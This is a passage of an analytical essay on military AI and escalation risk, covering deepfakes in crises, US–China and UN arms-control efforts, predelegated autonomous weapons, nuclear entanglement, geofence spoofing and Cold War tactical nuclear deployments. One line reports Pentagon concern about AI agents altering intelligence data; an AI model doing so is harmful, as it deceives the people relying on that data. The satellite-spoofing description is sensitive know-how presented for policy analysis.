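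### Fabricated evidence in a regional crisis

AI makes it easy to produce false images, voices and documents, which make it harder for governments to read signals. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that such fakes undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. He thought this doubt would also make it harder for the United States to unite people behind deterring or resisting an attack. A US military counter-intelligence official told Defense One that the fakes would damage all intelligence gathering by making every source more suspect.

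A fabricated video could show a coastguard cutter burning after an attack that never happened. A government with ships and satellites nearby can probably check this within hours, but the public may demand a response sooner. Smaller states in the region may have no way to check. A third party might also make the video, hoping to start a fight between the two sides.

Genuine evidence becomes less useful as well. Suppose a government's autonomous boat fires by mistake, and the government hands over the boat's logs to prove it. The other government cannot easily check them against anything of its own, and it knows that AI can fabricate convincing records. Between well-equipped rivals, this may be a greater problem than invented attacks, because it removes one of the few ways to show that a machine malfunctioned.

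Uncertainty about an enemy's forces is not always dangerous. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception more than battlefield awareness. A state that cannot be sure of finding all of its enemy's nuclear missiles has less reason to try a disarming strike. But uncertainty can also hinder signalling, because a government that moves ships to send a message needs the other side to see them.

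Fakes mainly damage the credibility of words and pictures. An opponent that can follow a fleet with its own radar does not need to rely on them, so deception makes costly physical signals more valuable, while uncrewed forces make those signals less costly. Even radar and satellite data are not entirely safe. Bradley said that the Pentagon was working to protect its intelligence data from AI agents that could alter it. There is still little evidence that fakes affect crises. Bradley and the other officials described influence campaigns and a deepfake prank by Bradley's staff, but none of them cited a crisis between two armed states that a fake had made worse.

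### The Incidents at Sea Agreement and a counterpart for machines

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with similar misunderstandings through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk of a war that neither side wants. Horowitz cites four common kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections or observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting forces' readiness or activities.

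The usual model for agreements on military AI is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which mainly set rules for encounters at sea. In the 1960s, the two countries' warships had shadowed each other so closely that some collided. The agreement told commanders to stay far enough away to avoid collisions and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The two governments also agreed to give notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and their navies met regularly to review incidents. The rules covered conventional encounters on the high seas anywhere in the world, but did not limit how many ships either side could send to a region or what weapons the ships could carry. Horowitz judges that the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

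The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement does not fit uncrewed forces well. Its definition of a warship requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and its definition of aircraft includes only manned ones. A new agreement would therefore have to cover uncrewed craft explicitly.

Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" under which states would share information about AI-enabled systems, especially those already in the field, and notify each other of accidents. It could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a grant to CNAS, a Washington think tank, to explore the idea and test it through games and adversarial review. CNAS (2024) proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems mainly to avoid dangerous US–China incidents. An agreement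 of this kind would clearly cover a regional conventional system, such as a patrol boat in the South China Sea.

Horowitz expects it to work best in peacetime but sees a problem with disclosure. Information that reassures a rival may also reveal what a system can do, help the rival make its own machines more reliable, or even show how to defeat the system. If an opponent learns that a boat always turns away when another vessel comes within 500 metres, it can use its own ships to herd the boat out of the area.

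The 1972 agreement suggests a partial solution, because its main rules concerned behaviour that another captain could see. A counterpart for autonomous craft could set minimum distances and approach speeds, and restrict the use of targeting radar, without anyone having to establish how much autonomy a boat has. Software might keep to such limits more consistently than a tired crew. But captains also resolve close encounters by talking to each other, so each owner would need someone available to answer the radio for its boats.

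### Markings and hotlines

Governments could also agree to mark autonomous craft with a light, a painted sign or a radio signal. The international collision rules offer a precedent, since they require a ship that cannot manoeuvre normally to show two red lights at night. A captain who knew that an approaching boat had no crew might be more willing to see a strange turn as a fault. But the captain would also know that shooting at it would kill no one, which could make an unnecessary shot more tempting.

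A permanent "no crew" mark on a boat is fairly easy to check by camera or up close. A light signalling autonomous mode would be much less reliable, since the owner could leave it off. Neither would show whether someone had ordered a particular attack.

That would require governments to talk, and several current proposals include a hotline. Its value depends on how often a government would lie. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that autonomous boats have opened fire in 30 similar crises, 20 times on orders and ten times because of a malfunction. Before any call, the chance that a given shot was deliberate is 67 per cent. All ten governments whose boats malfunctioned call to say so, but 16 of the 20 attackers also call and falsely make the same claim. Since 16 of the 26 callers are lying, a call lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only to 62 per cent.

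The call would be more informative if the government also took a step that attackers are less willing to take. If all ten honest governments also withdrew their boats from the region but only two of the attackers did, the chance of a deliberate attack among governments that call and withdraw would fall to two in 12, or 17 per cent. A hotline can help a government explain such a step and arrange for the other side to verify it.

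A crisis hotline also works only if both sides answer it. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials refused American calls over the existing military crisis line after the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote that Chinese officials wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, which can take days. Fighting between machines may leave much less time. CNAS (2021) noted that scholars in both countries expect autonomous systems to speed up combat beyond human control, an idea known as a battlefield "singularity" in China and "hyperwar" in the United States. A hotline is therefore more useful after a single shot at sea than during a rapid exchange between automated cyber defences.

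### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, not an autonomous boat or software that picks a target for a conventional missile, even if the strike could lead to a nuclear crisis. CNAS (2022) had already noted that nuclear command in both countries required a human decision but shipboard defences in a naval confrontation did not. Retired Chinese military leaders who spoke with a CNAS author regarded American principles for responsible military AI as a bad-faith attempt to avoid negotiated limits.

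Multilateral efforts cover more kinds of weapon but have lost support. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, cover military AI in general, including regional conventional systems. Hiebert traces their record in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the next one, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the *Pathways to Action* document, and the United States and China did not. A commission whose report informed that document recommended human responsibility throughout a system's life and a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes. The signatories have not created a limit that either Washington or Beijing has accepted in any theatre.

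Such agreements may still have some use. CNAS argued that norms among like-minded states can create "islands" of agreement that influence others, although a bilateral deal may be easier to reach because only one other party has to adopt it. Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported that Geiss nevertheless saw broad agreement that the law of war applies to AI weapons and that humans must keep control over the use of force.

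In September 2026 two members of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two sides could not use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

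The proposals go beyond nuclear launch decisions, but most concern nuclear command and cyberattacks. Jiang's military hotline for AI incidents is the measure in the report most likely to help after a regional clash between conventional forces. The red lines would also matter in a regional war if conventional and nuclear forces shared a network. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a less specific measure later that month. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue and a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version, in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents". Lonergan's *Can Washington and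 China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures. They include no means of verification or enforcement and leave both countries free to develop AI as they wish.

The announcements do not define an incident. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentioned an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country, and an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguished unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. None of these examples involved an autonomous weapon in a disputed sea. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.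 A channel designed around company reports might not suit a naval emergency, such as the loss of a ship.

In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

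Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described two different commitments, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover conventional systems in every region. The second was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This might not cover a decision to fire on a single vessel from a patrol boat, because people might not consider the shot major until after it had started a war.

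VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval is enough, an officer could send a squadron of autonomous boats into a strait in the morning and let them choose every target for the rest of the day.

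## Theory: command and control inside and beyond the theatre

Leaders can control a regional war only if they hear about events, and can change their forces' orders, before the fighting has moved on. AI can speed up the fighting much more than it speeds up cabinet decisions. An officer who approves a whole day of attacks in the morning has also made a decision that the government might have wanted to make itself.

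### From detection to the capital

A coastal state that expects an attack by missile boats in a strait goes through roughly the same steps each time its forces attack a vessel. A sensor detects the vessel, and operators classify it as hostile, neutral or unknown. The staff recommends a response, perhaps a missile from a shore battery. An officer with the necessary authority approves it, the battery fires, and a report goes to the capital.

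AI shortens some of these steps more than others. Software can watch many radar and video feeds at once, compare a contact with thousands of stored examples, and match it to the weapons in range, as Maven does. A person still gives approval, but may spend less time on it because the next target is already waiting. In the campaign against Iran, Maven helped US forces strike a target about every four minutes, day and night, although many staffs were working in parallel. AI does not shorten the missile's flight time. The report reaches the capital somewhat sooner, but officials still have to find the ministers, brief them and get them to agree.

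Predelegation, which is advance authority to use a weapon, applies at the approval step and is much older than AI. American rules of engagement, for example, let a unit's commander answer a hostile act without asking headquarters first. With an autonomous weapon, approval comes before detection. An officer approves a type of target, an area and a period, and the machine applies that approval to any matching target it detects.

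Several governments defended this arrangement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that ended in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one session, Singapore's delegate says air defences may face threats only seconds away, which leaves too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel's delegate says people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey accepts the draft on the understanding that machines may act within limits that a person authorised earlier.

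The table below uses invented times, in minutes, to show how these changes affect political control. In this example, both sides have the same equipment, and each starts preparing its reply when the other's missile hits.

| Step | Staff without AI | AI with human approval | Machine with predelegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Classification | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation | 15 | 1 | 1 |
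| Approval | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Firing and flight | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total per attack | 45 | 10 | 6 |
| Report reaches leaders after first hit | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Further hits before the report arrives | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Further hits if leaders then take 30 minutes to decide | 1 | 5 | 9 |

In the table, leaders learn of the first hit before the enemy responds when AI is not used, but only after two more hits when it is, even though an officer approves every shot. Having a human in the loop therefore does not ensure that the government is involved in decisions to fire. Commanders often wait before responding, so most crises would move more slowly than the table shows. But a commander who expects the other side to fire within ten minutes has a reason not to wait.

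Predelegation can also extend to weapons that leaders would never knowingly release, a worry that arose over Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba in 1962. The danger of predelegating conventional weapons depends on what they hit.

### Posen's theory and its extension to AI

Barry Posen's warning about NATO attacks on Soviet radars and submarines is part of a general theory of how a conventional war can turn nuclear even though neither side wants it to. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, examines how AI would affect each of the three causes Posen identified.

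One cause is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. A government may buy long-range missiles to defend an ally, but an opponent sees that they could also destroy its own nuclear launchers. Johnson is most concerned with AI that improves conventional weapons of this kind. An opponent cannot tell whether better software for finding mobile launchers is intended for a regional war or a disarming strike.

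The confusion of war, often called the "fog of war", can also lead to escalation. Commanders act on late and partial reports, and they tend to assume the worst. AI should reduce some of this confusion, yet Johnson expects the speed and complexity of digital warfare to put more strain on decision-makers. There are also more sources of confusion. In one of Johnson's examples, a third party hacks a state's nuclear command system and disguises the origin of the intrusion. The state mistakes it for the start of an attack by its main rival and responds accordingly.

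The last cause Posen identifies is offensive doctrine. Armed forces often prefer to attack an enemy's bases, radars and headquarters early rather than wait for its missiles and aircraft to arrive. In a regional war, these attacks bring the fighting closer to any nuclear forces nearby. AI makes such a campaign more attractive to planners because a staff that can process hundreds of targets a day can attempt to disable a whole air-defence network at once.

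Johnson also argues that technology affects escalation mainly through what governments believe about the balance of power. If so, a regional limit helps prevent escalation only to the extent that the opponent believes in it. The article describes mechanisms rather than cases, so it cannot show how often a crisis would unfold in any of these ways.

### Entanglement: a worked case

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, analysed a closely related problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Entanglement means that regional conventional forces and nuclear forces depend on the same sensors, networks or bases. For instance, American early-warning satellites detect the launch of both conventional and nuclear missiles. In a regional war, an enemy might attack these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. Washington could interpret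 their loss as preparation for a nuclear strike.

Caitlin Talmadge raised a similar concern in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). A conventional American campaign against China's missiles, submarines and air defences would also endanger part of its nuclear arsenal. Talmadge argued that under the stress of war, Chinese leaders might reasonably fear that Washington wanted to disarm them, and might consider limited nuclear use the least bad response. China has since built hundreds of missile silos and enlarged its arsenal, so losing one submarine should frighten Beijing less than it would have in 2017.

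In a hypothetical example of AI use, State A must get supply ships across an enclosed sea where State B has 20 attack submarines that could sink them. State A sends underwater drones to find these submarines. It uses a geofence to keep the drones in that sea and programs them to strike only attack submarines. But State B also keeps four submarines armed with nuclear missiles in the same waters.

Suppose the software mistakes a missile submarine for an attack submarine in 15 per cent of encounters. If the drones meet each of the four once, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent. If they meet each of them three times, it is 1 − 0.85¹², or 86 per cent. (The calculation treats the errors as independent. If the software keeps making the same mistake about the same submarine, the chance rises less with each encounter, but that submarine is in much greater danger.)

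Better software would reduce this risk but increase another. The drones have to identify the missile submarines to avoid attacking them, and a network that can identify them can also report where they are. State B might then conclude that State A could sink all four on command. Even if the drones never attack the wrong submarine and never leave the sea to which State A confined them, State B has reasons to move its missile submarines out, attack the network that tracks them, or give their captains more authority to launch.

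A radar that guides a region's air defences may also help warn of a nuclear attack, and the AI that recommends it as a target may have no information about this second role. Staff can put known nuclear-related sites, such as fixed radars, on a no-strike list, but this works much less well for submarines, mobile launchers and communications links, whose purpose the owner keeps secret. A government could disclose which of its systems serve nuclear forces, but that would give the enemy a list of its most valuable targets.

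Entanglement may prevent some attacks. An attacker who knows that a radar has a nuclear role may leave it alone, which gives the defender a reason to mix nuclear and conventional systems deliberately. But the attacker has to know about the nuclear role and have time to consider it, and both are less likely in a campaign that runs on machine-generated target lists.

### Command outside the theatre

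Even when a weapon is confined to one region, it often depends on people and equipment far outside that region. An underwater drone, for example, may carry a model that engineers trained in their own country on recordings from several oceans. Analysts in another country may check its reports, and a headquarters elsewhere may decide how confident the model must be before the drone attacks.

An enemy may want to attack this equipment early. Johnson describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox" in which both sides gain a reason to strike first when a state's forces rely on one resource, such as a data network. The enemy wants to destroy the network before its owner can use it, and the owner wants to use it before losing it. If the network is outside the theatre, either choice widens the war.

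A faulty update to shared software can also cause the same mistake in several theatres at once. If a retrained model mistakes fishing boats for warships, every fleet that installs it may start making that error on the same day, which seldom happens with human captains on different oceans.

A state could put the computers, data and analysts inside the theatre. This would make the war less dependent on the homeland and on long-distance links, and give the enemy fewer reasons to attack outside the theatre. But it would also place the most valuable equipment within easy reach of the enemy. The regional force would depend less on the government, because its commander would have a complete system and could keep fighting when the link to the capital failed.

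### American and Chinese command systems

The United States has built its main system, Maven, around broad access, so staffs in many places see the same picture and recommendations. American doctrine encourages commanders to act on their own initiative within a superior's intent. Software that lets a small staff find and attack targets quickly suits that doctrine, and it increases the amount of force that a fairly junior officer can direct before officials in Washington pay attention.

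Evidence on China is less direct. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to help with decisions ranging from global strategy to individual targets. According to the paper, the PLA regards such tools as a way to compensate for weaknesses it sees in its officer corps.

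Officers may find it hard to overrule software that their superiors bought to correct the failings they see in the officer corps. The same tools can also let a distant headquarters direct units that it once had to leave to local commanders. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. This centralisation keeps decisions closer to political leaders, but it also makes units more dependent on communication links. If the links fail, local units must either stop or act on instructions written earlier.

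Many of the requests concern the western Pacific without naming it. Probasco and colleagues found many projects to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, as well as technology to counter American satellites. Both could affect nuclear forces if the sensors found missile submarines or the counter-satellite technology disabled warning satellites. Chinese doctrine adds to the concern because it calls for paralysing an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. Conventional and nuclear forces are most likely to share these parts of a military.

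The PLA also asked for software that predicts political events from news reports, social media and business data. Probasco and colleagues think governments must therefore reconsider how they signal in a crisis. If a government moved a fleet to reassure Chinese officials, a program might score the movement together with thousands of news stories, some of them false, before the officials assessed it. The government would not know which inputs the program had weighted most heavily.

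A request for bids shows what someone wanted to buy, not whether the product worked or a unit used it. Most of the projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The documents exclude classified purchases and are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check how they were interpreted. They support the conclusion that both countries want AI to speed up decisions and that neither plans to keep it in one theatre, but they provide little evidence about which country would lose control sooner.

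### Written limits on time and area

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding.

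The directive sets no maximum duration or area, so a commander planning a month-long patrol of an entire sea can comply as fully as one planning a ten-minute defence of a harbour. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, are exempt from the senior review. The directive can be changed by the department that wrote it, and it covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets to people.

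The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These rules should reduce civilian deaths, and a weapon restricted to a small area and a short mission also has fewer chances to cause an incident. However, the rules are mainly meant to protect people in war, and at one point this aim conflicts with preventing escalation.

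The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. This is sensible for protecting civilians, since such targets are unlikely to turn out to be civilian objects. But missiles, radars and warships are also the objects most likely to have a nuclear role, and the restriction would allow a drone to sink a nuclear-missile submarine. A rule against escalation would also need to list military targets that autonomous weapons must not attack.

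The UN text has become less demanding in some respects. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. It also called for a "defined perimeter", a way to switch the weapon off in time, and a guarantee that the machine could not significantly change its own mission. By the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the text no longer included the limit on the number of engagements. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate asked for that limit to be restored and noted that the text set no precise limit on area or time. The delegate also said that some measures required only that users be *able* to impose a limit. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, while Bangladesh feared that the wording would make safeguards optional.

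The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. It requires control and human judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened it. The report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A limit on a machine's area of operation does little if nobody has to show that the machine reliably stays within it. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate said that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

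Support for firmer rules was broad outside the main military powers. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that in October, 163 states in the General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. But the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a proposal by seven countries to start negotiations failed at the November review conference in Geneva, which needed consensus. According to Anews, the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol during its two further years of work.

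### Geofences under jamming

A geofence relies on the craft's position, which most uncrewed craft get from satellite navigation. Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out with a stronger signal (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing).

A jammed boat can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error grows over time. If the error grows by one nautical mile an hour and the patrol area ends three miles inside the political boundary, the boat can continue for about three hours before it might cross the boundary without detecting that it has. A wider margin gives the boat more time but leaves more water unpatrolled.

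Spoofing is harder to detect because the boat still appears to have a valid position. In 2013 a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin tried it, with the owner's consent, on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. Their false signals turned the yacht off its course while its displays showed it travelling in a straight line. An enemy could in principle use the same method to steer an armed boat across a boundary and then accuse its owner of an attack.

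Designers can program the boat to check its satellite position against motion sensors, radar images of the coast or the seabed, and to stop if they disagree. Every response to a lost position has a drawback. A boat that stops may drift across the line or fall into enemy hands. If it heads for home, the enemy can clear a patrol area with a jammer, and if it carries on, the geofence can't reliably contain it. Asking an operator, as Directive 3000.09 permits, will often fail too, because an enemy who jams navigation will probably try to jam the radio link.

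A geofence that restricts where a boat can go does not limit where its weapons land. A boat 10 miles inside the boundary can hit a port 50 miles beyond it if its missiles have the range. The owner needs a separate limit on target locations, and enforcing it requires accurate positions for both the target and the boat. Arming the boat only with short-range weapons is a cruder solution, but jamming cannot extend their range.

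### Circuit breakers

Interactions between automated systems can also run out of control. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. US regulators found that a large trader had started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price. Other automated traders bought and quickly resold the contracts, many of them to one another, so trading volume surged while real demand collapsed. Nobody had planned the crash, and each program was roughly following its instructions.

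The fall in futures ended after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. The existing market-wide circuit breakers had not triggered that day because the fall did not reach their threshold. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which halted trading after a sharp price move.

Writers on military AI use the episode to imagine a "flash war", in which two sides' machines react to each other faster than people can follow. A military circuit breaker might stop all autonomous fire in a region after a certain number of shots or losses, until a person allows it to resume. The limit on the number of engagements that the UN experts removed from their draft could have served this purpose. It would have to apply to the whole force, because 30 boats limited to two attacks each could still make 60 attacks.

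The comparison with markets fails because two armed forces have no shared operator that can stop both at once. All trades in those futures passed through one exchange, which could halt everyone at the same moment. If one side's boats stop after five shots, the other side can provoke five shots with cheap decoys and then attack. The breaker might still allow close self-defence, but both sides' machines could keep exchanging fire under that exception.

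The two sides could instead agree on a joint pause. Each would need to see that the other had stopped, for example because its boats had turned away and switched off their targeting radars. They would also need to agree in advance on the threshold for triggering the pause, and a threshold chosen for one kind of crisis can easily miss another, as happened with the stock market's older circuit breakers. Stock exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades from the flash crash, but a pause at sea cannot bring back a ship, so a circuit breaker there is mainly useful for preventing further attacks. It works best when both governments already want to stop.

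### When speed gives leaders time

Faster staff work can give leaders time to make decisions that would otherwise fall to a regional commander. Suppose the coastal state learns that enemy boats will be ready to fire in 45 minutes, and wants to be able to destroy them first. With the times in the table, a staff without AI needs 30 minutes to prepare and five to fire, which leaves ten minutes to decide. A message to the capital takes at least 25 minutes, so the regional commander must decide alone. With AI, preparation and firing take six minutes, which leaves 39. The question can then reach the leaders with up to 14 minutes for discussion.

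This benefit exists only if the state uses the time for consultation. A commander may prefer to fire 39 minutes early, before the enemy moves or finds the battery. The enemy may also use AI to get ready in 15 minutes instead of 45. The coastal state would then have nine minutes to decide, one fewer than before either side adopted the software.

There is little time to save in air defence against a missile already in flight, as Singapore's delegate pointed out. Planned strikes offer more opportunity, because the target will still be there in an hour and firing early gains little. A government could require its forces to use part of the time saved for a second check, or to ask the capital before attacking anything that might have a nuclear role. Such a rule has few drawbacks in peacetime, but in war commanders would see targets escape because of it, and the pressure to drop it would grow as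 their side's position worsened.

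## The historical record: nuclear weapons stationed in regions

From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed thousands of tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield) outside their own territory. Both governments tried to control these weapons from Washington and Moscow, and declassified files show some of the orders. For several deployments, historians can at least partly establish whether the weapons stayed confined, who could fire them, what the other side inferred from them, and whether the conflict stayed in the region.

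### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when an American plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Those missiles could reach the United States, and the Soviet force there also had shorter-range nuclear weapons for fighting off an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 98 warheads for the shorter-range weapons: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. The warheads stayed in Cuba for 59 days.

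Commanders needed codes from Moscow to launch the long-range missiles, but not to fire the tactical weapons. In September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let commanders use the tactical weapons against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said thirty years later that commanders had received the same authority orally before they left for Cuba. On 27 October Malinovsky (1962) cabled the Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliyev, to forbid any nuclear use without orders from Moscow. The Archive regards this ban as indirect support for Gribkov's account, and thinks Soviet troops would very probably have fired nuclear weapons at an American landing. Nobody can be sure of that, but the ban gave little protection against nuclear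 use if an attack cut communications with Moscow.

These weapons made an invasion more dangerous but could not deter one, because Washington did not know the warheads were there. China's secret entry into Korea in 1950 had a similar effect. American analysts saw a Luna launcher in photographs but discounted the possibility that it had a nuclear warhead. They also mistook the cruise missiles, which could have destroyed the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, for conventional coastal defences. On 2 November General Maxwell Taylor, the most senior US officer, told President John F. Kennedy that the invasion plans were feasible if no one used battlefield nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

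The shot that came closest to starting a war was conventional. Serhii Plokhy, a historian at Harvard, reconstructed it for Air & Space Forces Magazine from Soviet officers' recollections and newly released Russian documents. On the morning of 27 October, Pliyev ordered his troops to fire only if the Americans attacked them directly. Soviet radar then tracked an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over the missile sites for more than an hour while Pliyev, who had a kidney disease, was resting and out of reach. Two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, knew they needed his permission to fire, but they feared that the plane's photographs would soon reach Washington. They gave the order, and a missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

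Kennedy assumed that Moscow had decided to shoot, and called the shot an escalation. His defence secretary could not reconcile it with the message that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had just sent. Malinovsky's written report to Khrushchev (1962) is timed at 10:45 the next morning, more than 16 hours after the shot. Plokhy argues that the news alarmed Khrushchev and helped persuade him to withdraw the missiles. The unauthorised shot may therefore have shortened the crisis, but only because Kennedy held back the retaliatory strike that his advisers had planned for such a case.

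There was also danger beyond Cuba. On the same day, another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew over Soviet territory, and officials in Washington worried that Soviet leaders would see the flight as the last step before an attack. In the Atlantic, American ships and aircraft were hunting four Soviet submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, had to surface that night because its batteries were exhausted.

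The National Security Archive (2022) has published the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59. He recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, and more than 300 cannon shells fired past the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo crew.

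Vadim Orlov, the head of the submarine's radio intercept unit, gave a different account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In his version, Savitsky's outburst came before the submarine surfaced, and Savitsky decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and a political officer. The sequence remains uncertain because neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower, the accounts date from decades later, and Arkhipov avoided discussing the torpedo. The accounts agree, however, that a few people on board made the decision without Moscow's involvement.

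Moscow first planned to leave the tactical weapons behind and train Cubans to operate them. Its envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, changed his mind after the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American planes and told Cuba's UN representative that the country had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had probably made up, forbade the transfer. In 1992 Castro said he would have approved using the weapons against an American attack (Los Angeles Times, 1992). If Moscow had followed its first plan, the weapons would have been controlled by a third government, Cuba's, which had much less to lose from a wider war.

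### American weapons in Europe and South Korea

The United States kept far more tactical weapons in Europe, and for much longer. Using a declassified Pentagon history, Norris, Arkin and Burr found that complete weapons arrived in Britain in September 1954 and in West Germany in March 1955. There were almost 3,000 in NATO Europe by 1960 and about 7,300 at the peak in 1971, roughly half of them in West Germany. The National Security Archive puts the peak at 8,000, in the 1960s, and says more than 100 remain.

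In 1955 NATO's air forces rehearsed a nuclear war confined to Europe in an exercise called Carte Blanche. Bundeswehr's *History of defence planning* reports that eleven nations took part with more than 3,000 aircraft, which flew 12,347 sorties. The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War* reports that, according to leaked results, 268 of the 335 simulated explosions were inside West Germany, and that officials calculated 1.7 million dead. Washington might have considered such a war limited, but West Germans would have lost the country that the weapons were supposed to defend. The West German government and others then pressed for more say in NATO's nuclear planning.

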